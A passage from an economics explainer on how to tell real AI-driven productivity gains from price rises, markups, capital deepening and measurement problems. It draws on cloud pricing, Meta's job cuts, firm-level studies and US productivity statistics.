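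The price per sale would answer the question, but Meta doesn't publish it for all its adverts. An analyst can still estimate a range for the growth in Meta's output, from 10% if none of the price rise reflects better adverts to about 25% if all of it does. Meta's costs, excluding the legal charge, grew 36%, which is faster than even the higher estimate, although some of those costs are for products such as Muse that have yet to earn much.

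### Markups and market power

A company that faces little competition can raise its price without improving anything. Economists therefore distinguish revenue productivity (sales per unit of input) from physical productivity (quantity produced per unit of input).

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, measured both physical productivity (output for a given amount of inputs) and revenue productivity (sales for a given amount of inputs) at American factories that made simple products such as bread, concrete and cardboard boxes. The census recorded quantities as well as sales for these products, so the researchers could calculate each factory's prices. Factories with high physical productivity tended to charge less than others, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. A business can therefore look more efficient than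 it is when productivity is measured from sales, because it charges high prices. New factories charged less than established ones, so revenue productivity understated their efficiency.

Company accounts contain sales but rarely quantities, so they can show only revenue productivity. An analyst can try to estimate the markup separately. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) did this for publicly traded American companies in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, using this formula:

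> markup = percentage rise in output from 1% more variable inputs × revenue ÷ cost of variable inputs

Variable inputs are those a company can adjust quickly, such as materials. A company's markup is its price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If 1% more variable inputs raises output by 0.85%, and those inputs cost half of revenue, the markup is 0.85 ÷ 0.5, or 1.7. The average markup calculated this way, weighted by company size, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, though the typical company's markup barely changed. Most of the increase came from companies with already high markups, which raised them further and gained a larger share of sales.

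The main criticism is about which costs count as variable. De Loecker and colleagues used the cost of goods sold, which leaves out selling and administrative costs. Traina's *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018) added those costs and found only a modest increase in markups since 1980, because companies' spending had shifted from production towards things like marketing. De Loecker and colleagues reply that much of this spending is overhead, which doesn't grow with each extra sale, and that average profit rates also rose, from 1% to 8% of sales.

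For Microsoft, the choice determines whether the markup rose or fell. Its direct costs rose from about 31% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 32% in the same quarter of 2026, so its markup fell by about 4% on the narrow measure. With research, sales and administration costs included, the markup rose by about 2%. Neither number is reliable enough to explain a margin change of less than one percentage point. Microsoft's direct costs also include depreciation on data centres, which it can't adjust quickly.

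A high markup doesn't prove that profit is excessive. Training an AI model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it costs very little, so a developer that charged only the cost of each extra answer would never recover the cost of training.

### The price of computing in 2026

Prices can also rise because a product is scarce, even when many companies sell it. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and Microsoft was still short of capacity in October.

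Several rental prices have risen since then. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports the year's second price increase for Capacity Blocks, AWS's reservations of AI chips, effective from July. The specialist cloud company Nebius raised its rates in October. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, its hourly price rose 17% for Nvidia's H100 chip, from $3.85 to $4.50, and 21% for the newer B300, from $7.85 to $9.50.

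Prices that customers actually pay have risen less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes an index of completed rentals at specialist cloud companies, which stood at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% over 30 days. That is within the $2–3 range of late 2025. A chip would normally rent for less after a year, so a steady price is a sign of shortage. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but the two series cover different rentals and can't be compared directly.

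AWS told ITPro that the first price increase, in January, reflected supply and demand (*AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*). An observer quoted by InfoQ (2026) thought cloud companies were instead passing on their suppliers' higher prices. Nebius's price list gives some support to the second explanation. During a memory shortage, Nebius raised the price of ordinary memory by 41%, about twice the percentage increase for its AI chips.

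Either cause raises the margin on machines a company already owns. Suppose the price of the $100 server in the earlier example rises to $120. Its yearly rent then has to rise from $50 to $54.59 to recover the extra $20 over six years with a 10% return.

| | Server bought for $100 | Server bought for $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $54.59 | $54.59 |
| Running costs | $20 | $20 |
| Depreciation | $16.67 | $20 |
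| Operating income | $17.92 | $14.59 |
| Operating margin | 33% | 27% |

The new server earns the same 27% margin as the old one did before the price rise. The old server's margin rises to 33% because its depreciation is based on what the company paid for it. A cloud company with many older machines would therefore report a higher margin, without any gain in productivity, until it had replaced them.

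The July price rise probably explains only a small part of AWS's higher margin. If Capacity Blocks were 5% of AWS's third-quarter revenue, the increase added about $0.4 billion to both revenue and operating income, and half a percentage point to the margin. Capacity Blocks would have to be about 37% of revenue to explain the whole reported rise from 34.6% to 38.7%. Amazon doesn't publish the share, but AWS has promised not to raise prices on its standard pay-as-you-go and savings plans. It could have cut discounts to large customers, which outsiders wouldn't see.

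A shortage can raise a company's profits without giving it lasting market power. If rents fall as new data centres open, the shortage was the cause. If they stay high while machines stand idle, market power is more likely. The distinction doesn't matter for measuring productivity, because an analyst has to take the price rise out of revenue either way.

### Case D: a real gain that customers receive

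An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss a productivity gain because competition forced the company to pass it on to customers. In Case C, a cloud company doubled its output and cut its cost per unit from 76 cents to 66, and its operating margin rose to 40%. Case D has the same machines, staff and output, but rivals make the same improvement and prices fall 13%.

| $ million, unless marked | Start | Case C | Case D |
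|---|---|---|---|
| Output, valued at the original prices | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Revenue | 100 | 200 | 174 |
| Running costs | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Capital charge at 10% | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Operating margin | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| Economic profit | 24 | 68 | 42 |
| Economic profit, share of revenue | 24% | 34% | 24% |
| Total cost per unit of output | $0.76 | $0.66 | $0.66 |
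| Total cost per dollar of revenue | $0.76 | $0.66 | $0.76 |

Productivity has risen 15%, as in Case C, but economic profit is still 24% of revenue and a dollar of revenue still costs 76 cents to produce. Someone with only the accounts would conclude that nothing had improved. The operating margin rises by one point only because lower prices have raised capital per dollar of revenue.

Producing 200 units the old way would have cost $152 million, so the better method saves $20 million a year. The lower prices save customers $26 million, which is more than the whole gain. The company's economic profit is $42 million, compared with $48 million in Case A, where it doubled in size without becoming more productive.

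In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) compared productivity growth with profits across American business, excluding farms, from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of a new cost saving innovators keep as extra profit. He estimated that they keep about 7% at first, and that competition shrinks this share by about 20% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, a permanent saving of $100 a year is worth $1,111 today, and the innovator's part of it is worth $24. That is 2.2%, the share Nordhaus reports.

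On that average, the company would keep about $0.4 million of its $20 million yearly saving, which is too little to notice in its accounts. The average covers the whole economy over half a century, including many industries where ideas are easy to copy. A company with patents, or with customers who find it hard to leave, could keep far more. The estimate also attributes measured productivity growth to innovators, although some of it comes from economies of scale and other causes.

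The falling price of AI output suggests that much of AI's own productivity gain has gone to customers. The price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. St. Amant and colleagues report that the price has continued to fall since then.

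In 2026 the rental price of an H100 has held steady or risen, while AI answers of a given quality have become cheaper. Jorgenson and Griliches's price method implies that companies are getting more answers from each hour of computing, unless sellers are accepting thinner margins. Sellers may well be doing so, since OpenAI is losing money and Anthropic has cut some of its prices.

Customers' bills have fallen much less than the price of an answer of a given quality, because many customers move to newer models and give them longer tasks. A falling price per token is therefore good evidence about the cost of old capabilities, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the seller will keep its margin.

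### Job cuts at Meta

Revenue per employee is the simplest productivity measure to calculate, but it is also one of the easiest to misread. In April 2026, Meta announced its largest job cuts since 2023, and its revenue per employee has risen sharply.

| Quarter to | Employees | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 78,450 | $51.2bn | $653,000 |
| March 2026 | 77,986 | $56.3bn | $722,000 |
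| June 2026 | 75,472 | $60.8bn | $806,000 |
| September 2026 (estimate) | 67,500 | $64.6bn | $957,000 |

The March figures come from Meta (2026). The June total still included about 8,000 people Meta laid off in May. The last row assumes that they then left and that headcount did not otherwise change.

On that estimate, revenue per employee rose 47% in a year. Revenue growth alone would have raised it 26%, without any reduction in staff. More than half of the revenue growth came from a higher price per advert, so the number of adverts shown per employee rose less, by 28%. Part of that increase comes from the servers Meta has bought, as with the bakery's larger oven.

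Meta's margin, by contrast, fell. Without the legal charge, its operating income was $22.88 billion, according to Xinhua, up 11% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 26%. If each of the 8,000 people cut cost $400,000 a year including shares, the cuts save $3.2 billion a year, or 1.2% of revenue, which is far less than the rise in other costs.

Headcount is also a poor guide to total pay. CFO Dive reported in late 2025 that Meta's pay costs were growing faster because of technical hires, especially in AI. If a company replaces three people who earn $300,000 each with one researcher who earns $1 million, it has two fewer employees and pays $100,000 more. Replacing employees with contractors also lowers headcount, but the company still pays for the work as a purchased service.

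Meta's own explanation for the 8,000 job cuts, in a memo from its head of personnel, was that they would help to "offset the other investments we're making", not that AI had done those people's work (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Meta expects its capital spending to rise from about $72 billion in 2025 to $135–145 billion in 2026. If it divides that spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, the increase alone would add $8–12 billion of depreciation in its first full year, about three times what the job cuts save.

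Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026) attributes an 85% rise in Meta's revenue per employee over three years to job cuts and AI improvements to adverts and content. Both probably contributed, but the figure doesn't show how much each added. The three years also begin around the time of an earlier round of more than 21,000 job cuts, when Meta had an unusually large staff for its revenue.

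A change in sales mix can raise revenue per employee without job cuts. Suppose a company has 100 cloud employees who each bring in $1 million and 900 shop employees who each bring in $300,000. If the cloud business doubles its staff and revenue, the company's revenue per employee rises 15%, from $370,000 to $427,000, although employees in each business bring in the same amount as before. This effect matters little at Meta, which earns 98% of its revenue from advertising, but a lot at Amazon.

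### What would attribute a saving to AI

To credit AI with a saving, a company has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For a product, the best way to do this is a controlled test in which the company gives the AI tool to one randomly chosen group and not to another. For data centres, it can compare the full cost of the same computing before and after a change. For office work, it can show that fewer people handled the same amount of work to the same standard, then subtract the cost of the AI from the saving.

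Most public claims fall short of that. The table lists grades for some claims by the companies or their researchers, several of which were made on the earnings calls that S&P Global summarises.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft researchers: sorting AI requests by length halves the chips needed | The same requests, served both ways | Good, but for one hour in one region |
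| Meta: advertisers who followed an AI assistant's advice got nearly 5% more sales or other responses | Comparison with similar businesses | Fair |
| Amazon: shoppers who use Rufus, an AI assistant, are 60% more likely to buy | Comparison with shoppers who don't use it | Weak |
| Microsoft: the new Cobalt processor is 50% faster than the last one | Speed, without the cost | Weak |
| Alphabet: AI speeds up programmers and saves work in the finance team | No figures | Can't be graded |
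| Meta: Muse will be over ten times as cost-efficient within a year | A forecast | Can't be graded yet |

The Rufus claim is weak because people who ask a shopping assistant about a kettle are probably already planning to buy one. Suppose 16% of Rufus users buy something and 10% of other visitors do, so Rufus users are 60% more likely to buy. If 15% of the Rufus users would have bought anyway, the assistant made them only about 7% more likely to buy. Amazon could measure the effect by hiding Rufus from a random group of visitors and comparing that group's purchases per visitor with everyone else's.

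Meta's comparison is better because it uses similar businesses, but EconoTimes doesn't mention random assignment. Businesses that take up a new tool may be more ambitious than businesses of similar size in the same industry that don't. Meta said the assistant's users got nearly 5% more responses at the same cost per response and spent 9% more. If both figures described the same businesses over the same period, the cost per response would have risen by about 4%, so the figures presumably come from different measurements.

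Even a properly randomised test of advertising can overstate the gain. If one shoe shop gets the tool and its rival doesn't, some of the first shop's extra customers will have come from the rival. Once both shops have it, those gains cancel out, and the shops may just bid more for the same ad space. Meta's revenue would then rise, but the shops would sell little more. To detect this, Meta could give the tool to every advertiser in some randomly chosen regions and compare total sales there with those elsewhere.

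S&P Global notes that designing its own chips lets a cloud company keep profit that would otherwise go to an outside supplier. Suppose a chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100, and a cloud company designs an equally good one for $50, including the design work. The company's cost of computing halves, but the saving comes from cutting out a supplier, not from using AI. The economy as a whole gains nothing, because making the chip now takes $50 of resources instead of $30, and the supplier loses a $70 profit.

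The useful figure would compare the full cost of a fixed amount of computing on in-house chips, including design, electricity and the capital charge, with the cost of the same computing on the best chips available from other companies. Amazon has disclosed that its Trainium chips bring in billions of dollars a year, which shows that customers want them but doesn't show what they cost. A better measure is tokens per watt per dollar, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company uses internally. If Microsoft published this figure regularly, outsiders could check whether its data centres were becoming more productive, provided that the quality of work a token represented stayed the same.

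The staffing test would work well on Alphabet's finance team, because invoices are easy to count. If the team used to handle a million invoices a year with 100 people and now handled as many with 80, without making more mistakes and while spending less on AI than it saved in wages, AI would be the likely cause of the saving, as long as nothing else about the work had changed. Alphabet has said only that its AI agents free up resources to invest in growth.

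## Looking for productivity gains among AI buyers and in national statistics

A supplier's accounts record what customers pay for AI, which can be far more or far less than the AI is worth to them. In an earlier example, an insurer paid a cloud company $1 million a year for AI that drafts letters to claimants. Suppose the insurer has revenue of $100 million and spends $50 million on staff and $40 million on everything else, including a charge for its capital. The table shows three possible outcomes of the purchase, with the insurer serving the same customers in each.

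| $ million, unless marked | Before | AI saves $3m of staff time | Same saving, premiums cut by $2m | AI saves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Staff | 50 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| AI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other costs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Economic profit, share of revenue | 10% | 12% | 10.2% | 9% |
| Change in revenue per worker | | +6.4% | +4.3% | 0% |
| Change in total factor productivity | | +2.3% | +2.3% | −1.1% |
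| Cloud company's revenue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cloud company earns the same $1 million in all three cases, so its accounts can't show which one happened. The insurer's accounts are more useful, but the choice of measure matters. Revenue per worker exaggerates the gain because it ignores the AI bill. Profit hardly changes if the insurer passes the saving on in lower prices. Total factor productivity avoids both problems, but few researchers have the data it requires on every input and on prices for individual companies.

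### Comparing adopters with similar firms

The insurer's productivity might have risen without AI, so a researcher also needs to compare it with similar insurers that didn't buy AI. If productivity rises 5% over three years at the adopters and 3% at the others, the estimated effect of AI is 2 percentage points. This assumes that productivity would have grown at the same rate in both groups without AI. The best available check is to compare their growth before anyone adopted it. If the adopters' productivity was already growing by 2 percentage points more every three years, the estimated effect of AI falls to zero.

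Successful firms often adopt AI first because they have spare cash and better data, which can make AI's effect look larger than it is. The bias can also go the other way if struggling firms buy AI to cut costs. Matching each adopter with a non-adopter of the same industry, size and past growth removes part of the bias, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded, such as better managers. A stronger method uses something that pushed some firms towards AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

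Adopters can also grow by taking sales from rivals, like the shoe shop with the better advertising tool. If $2 million of sales moves from a non-adopter to an adopter, the gap between their sales widens by $4 million.

### What studies of AI-using firms have found

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) studied listed American companies from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. It used CVs and job adverts to estimate the share of each company's staff with AI skills. Where that share rose by one standard deviation more (a measure of the typical spread between companies), sales grew by roughly an extra fifth over the eight years. Employment grew by a similar extra amount, and the study found no clear gain in sales per worker or total factor productivity. The companies grew largely by launching new products.

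Because growing companies might hire more AI staff anyway, Babina and colleagues used companies' links to universities that had long been strong in AI research. Those links made AI staff easier to hire, whatever the company's prospects. The result resembles Case A, in which output and inputs grow together. AI helped these companies grow, but it didn't measurably raise output per unit of input.

The closest equivalent for the generative AI period is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which covers 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. An AI model scored the passages about AI in each company's annual report from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2022, 5% of companies scored 4 or 5. In 2025, 21% did, and two-thirds of those were technology companies.

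Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. Yu and colleagues call this a "J-curve", in which profitability dips during early adoption and then rises above its starting point. They found no link between AI adoption and capital spending or revenue per employee.

The margin result is weaker than it looks, and Yu and colleagues make no causal claim. The averages compare companies at different stages, so they don't show one company's margin falling and then recovering. They also mix industries. In 2025, 70% of software companies scored 5, against 40% of chip companies, and the two industries differ in many ways besides their use of AI. Net margin also includes gains on shares in other companies. A company earns a 5 partly by describing AI as central to its financial performance, which is easier to write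 in a profitable year.

The lack of a link with capital spending is easier to accept. Most companies rent AI, so they record the bill under running costs. The huge rise in capital spending is confined to fewer than six companies in the sample, and several of those both sell and use AI.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in companies' job adverts with their exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. It measures exposure by how closely the share prices of 1,784 listed companies moved with weekly growth in the use of agents. A company is more exposed if its shares tended to rise when that growth was fast. A company with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.1% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine.

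In a second test, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure just before the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent. Growth in job adverts didn't vary with exposure before the release, but over the following six months it was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The drop was concentrated in junior jobs, and advertised wages didn't fall.

This is careful evidence about hiring, but it doesn't show whether productivity rose. Companies might hire fewer people because agents do some of the work, or because the companies expect to sell less. Exposure also measures investors' opinion of a company, not its use of AI, although exposed companies later mentioned agents more often in their filings. Companies exposed to AI in general, as opposed to agents, raised their capital spending about 9% faster for each standard deviation of exposure. Some of them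 presumably build AI infrastructure instead of buying AI.

Two other studies from 2026 used surveys of firms. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, used a survey of more than 12,000 firms, most of them European, and estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of successful firms to adopt it first, the study used adoption among comparable American firms to predict which European firms would use AI.

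Four per cent would be a substantial gain, but it is a gain in output per worker, like the 6.4% in the insurer example. Some of it will have come from the software and equipment that firms bought along with AI. An earlier study by McElheran and colleagues (2025), cited by Yu and colleagues, found instead that AI adoption lowered productivity before raising it.

| Study | Growth | Margins | Productivity |
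|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Higher sales and employment | | No clear gain |
| Yu and colleagues | | Higher with deep adoption | No link with revenue per employee |
| Borri and colleagues | Fewer job adverts, no clear change in investment from exposure to agents | | Not measured |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Little effect on employment so far | | Little effect so far |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | No loss of jobs | | About 4% more output per worker |
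| McElheran and colleagues | | | Losses first, gains later |

All of these studies lag behind the technology. Borri and colleagues use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. OpenRouter handled 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 and 483 trillion in September 2026, and the share used by agents rose from 8.5% to 77%. Some of that growth reflects OpenRouter's popularity, but a study whose data end in 2025 still misses most of the use of agents.

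### American productivity growth since 2024

If AI's buyers are gaining a lot, national figures should eventually show it, even where the gain reaches customers through lower prices. Output per hour in American business, excluding farms, rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The higher figure in BLS's *Productivity* pages, 3.6%, is the third quarter's growth alone, expressed as an annual rate. Together, the two figures imply an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters, so one good quarter isn't much evidence of a new trend.

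The split between capital deepening and total factor productivity comes out once a year. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives it for 2025.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the make-up of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth of output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, concludes that capital spending, including on AI, supported productivity growth in 2025 more than efficiency did. This is correct, but the difference was small. Capital contributed less than it had the year before, and its contribution was the larger of the two because growth in total factor productivity, the measure of efficiency, slowed by much more.

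The 2025 split is also preliminary. The Bureau distinguishes 90 types of asset for earlier years but only six for the latest year, and one of those six covers all business equipment. If companies moved their spending from long-lived machines to AI servers, which cost more per year for each dollar spent, the preliminary figures would understate the increase in capital used and so overstate total factor productivity growth.

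Estimates of hours worked may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend in American productivity growth at 2.5% a year, up from below 2% between 2009 and 2019. But it warns that the records used to correct the job figures leave out unauthorised immigrants. If people drop out of the records while still working, measured hours will be too low and measured output per hour too high.

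Growth of 2.1% is about the same as the 2.2% average for 2019 to 2025, but a moderate gain from AI would be too small to detect in these figures. Yu and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 19.8% of American firms were using AI in April 2026. If each had become 2.3% more productive, as the insurer did, and all firms were the same size, national productivity would be about 0.5% higher. Spread over three years, that is 0.15 percentage points a year. Large firms are more likely to use AI, but even if users made up half the economy, the gain would be under 0.4 points a year. Both estimates are smaller than the 0.7-point fall in total factor productivity growth between 2024 and 2025.

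Industry figures also show no sign of a broad improvement in 2025. Total factor productivity rose in 7 of 19 major industries that year, led by wholesale trade, according to a BLS release carried by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, reports that total factor productivity grew faster in nine of the eleven most AI-intensive industries than in the economy as a whole from 2021 to 2024 (BEA, 2026). It does not claim that AI was the cause. Industries have the same selection problem as firms, since technology businesses were improving quickly long before they had generative AI. In computer systems design, for example, total factor productivity rose 24% between 2014 and 2019 and 29% over the next five years.

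### Data processing and software

BLS publishes output, combined inputs and total factor productivity for data processing, internet publishing and other information services, the industry closest to the cloud companies.

| Data processing and related services | Output | Combined inputs | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | +87% | +89% | −1% |
| 2019 to 2024 | +85% | +55% | +19% |

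The first row shows Case A for an entire industry, with output and inputs both nearly doubling. In the second row, the industry produced much more from each unit of input, but input growth still accounts for about 70% of output growth (measured in logarithms, so that the contributions of inputs and productivity add up to the total).

The improvement began too early for generative AI to explain all of it. Total factor productivity rose about 3.5% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 3.8% a year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and most of the AI build-out came later. The pandemic moved much business online, which probably filled existing data centres and spread fixed costs over more customers.

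The same industry looks far better when measured by output per hour. Hours worked in data processing and hosting rose just 0.9% in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, according to FRED's *Hours Worked for Information* (2026). If hours in the wider industry also grew 0.9% in 2024, its output per hour rose by more than 10%, three times the 3.4% rise in total factor productivity. Most of the difference comes from more capital and more purchased services.

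The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting and telecoms as well as data centres. The bank's economists think this may be an early effect of AI. But output per worker in the sector had already grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six points of the rise are unusual. The sector's largest companies were also adding data centres at record speed that year, so the extra growth may partly reflect capital spending.

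Software publishing may be a better place to look, because it needs less equipment and its programmers use AI heavily. Output per hour there rose 12.9% in 2025, after 4.0% in 2024, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Output grew 12.1% while hours fell 0.7%. The long-run average is 9.7% a year, so 2025 was good but not extraordinary. The same release gives no figure for data processing.

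### Imported chips and unfinished data centres

A data centre boom can raise GDP a lot or a little, depending on where the equipment comes from. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, $65 of it on imported servers and $35 on construction by American builders. Investment rises by $100, but GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $65 of imports and GDP rises by $35.

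Some well-known estimates of AI's effect on growth depend on how imports are treated. The economist Jason Furman calculated that American GDP, excluding investment in data centres and information technology, grew at a yearly rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Leaving out the investment while still subtracting the imports overstates the boom's contribution to growth. In the example, it would attribute $100 of GDP to the data centre instead of $35. Carpinelli and colleagues found that purchases of computers and related equipment grew at yearly rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, but that their contribution to GDP growth was much smaller after subtracting imports.

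Neither part of the $100 is a productivity gain. The builders' $35 of output takes labor and machinery to produce, so inputs rise along with output. The imported servers add to the country's capital, but they add nothing to output until they are in use. If they earn just enough to cover their running costs, depreciation and required return, the extra output counts as capital deepening. They raise total factor productivity only if they produce more than that.

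Data centres lower measured national productivity while they stand idle. National statistics generally record building work as it is done, so a half-built data centre can count towards the nation's capital before it has served any customers. Companies, by contrast, don't depreciate buildings until they are finished, so a building boom makes their profits look better than they should while making national productivity look worse.

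The effect on the whole economy is still modest. American businesses' capital input grew 2.7% in 2025, the same as in 2024 and well below the 4.7% a year of the 1990s. In the BEA figures, which cover only the start of the AI boom, computer hardware added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth from 2021 to 2024, down from 0.13 points in the years before. Software and research contributed more than before.

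### Investment that the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that statistics can hide the gains from a new technology while firms are learning to use it. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and write new procedures. The cost of this counts as an input, but the resulting skills, organisation and procedures don't count as output because nobody sells them.

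Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in all. In the first year, ten of them redesign the company's work around AI instead of making goods. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls 10%. If the redesign is worth the $1 million of goods they would have made, the company has produced $9 million of goods and a $1 million asset, and its productivity hasn't changed.

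In the second year all 100 go back to making goods, and the new way of working raises output to $10.2 million. Measured productivity rises 13%, to 2% above where it started. But suppose the redesign will be out of date in ten years and investors require a 10% return. The $1 million asset then costs $200,000 a year, exactly the value of the extra output. Once that cost is counted, productivity is still unchanged, because the company has paid for the whole improvement. The statistics therefore understate productivity in the first year and overstate it in the second.

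Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much uncounted investment of this kind had accompanied American spending on computers and software. When they included it, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was almost 16% above the official level. Federal Reserve economists (2026) also describe heavy investment before measurable gains as typical of general-purpose technologies, which most industries can use, as with electricity.

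Poor productivity figures alone can't confirm the J-curve, because they would look the same if AI didn't work. But if the J-curve argument is right, firms that reorganised early should show measured gains before firms that started late. Uncounted investment also distorts growth rates mainly while it is rising. A company that keeps ten workers on redesign year after year sees measured productivity fall only once, when it first moves them. The J-curve can therefore explain a few disappointing years, but it could explain a decade of them only if uncounted investment kept growing faster than its benefits.

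Statisticians already count software and research as investment, and new international guidelines recommend also treating data that a firm collects for its own use as an asset. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* applies this treatment to the years 2002 to 2024 and reports that it raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third. Collecting data becomes output and using it becomes an input, so the change can reveal previously uncounted growth while also moving some growth from total factor productivity to capital deepening.

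### Making computers and using them in the 1990s

Economists had a similar argument about computers. American productivity growth sped up by about one percentage point in the second half of the 1990s, and Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, asked how much of that came from information technology. They separated capital deepening, as businesses bought far more computers, software and communications equipment, from gains in total factor productivity, as the makers of computers and chips became much more efficient. Use of the equipment explained nearly half of the speed-up, and its production explained about another quarter of a percentage point. Together they accounted for around two-thirds.

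The Bureau's industry figures show how differently makers and users fared.

| | Output | Combined inputs | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics, 1995 to 2000 | +162% | +42% | +85% |
| Data processing, 1995 to 2000 | +52% | +114% | −29% |
| Broadcasting and telecoms, 1995 to 2000 | +63% | +82% | −10% |
| Data processing, 2000 to 2005 | +36% | −29% | +90% |
| Broadcasting and telecoms, 2000 to 2005 | +20% | 0% | +20% |

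Data processing and telecoms were both more productive in 2005 than in 1995, although in 2000 new equipment appeared to have made them less productive. Data processing recovered partly by shrinking, using 29% fewer inputs after the dot-com crash had closed many businesses. The industry's inputs jumped 53% in 1999 alone, so the exact size of its productivity fall and recovery is somewhat doubtful. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity grew 0.9% a year from 1990 to 2000 and 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007, after the investment boom had ended.

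In the AI boom, by contrast, American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that much of the server assembly is also abroad. Total factor productivity in the American computer and electronics industry rose only 3% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 85% in the late 1990s. If the United States is to have another productivity surge like the one in those years, much more of it will have to come from using the equipment.

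The other, more encouraging difference is that data processing became more productive between 2019 and 2024 while expanding quickly, whereas its productivity fell in the late 1990s. The comparison will be fairer once the figures include 2025 and 2026, when the cloud companies bought most of their AI equipment.
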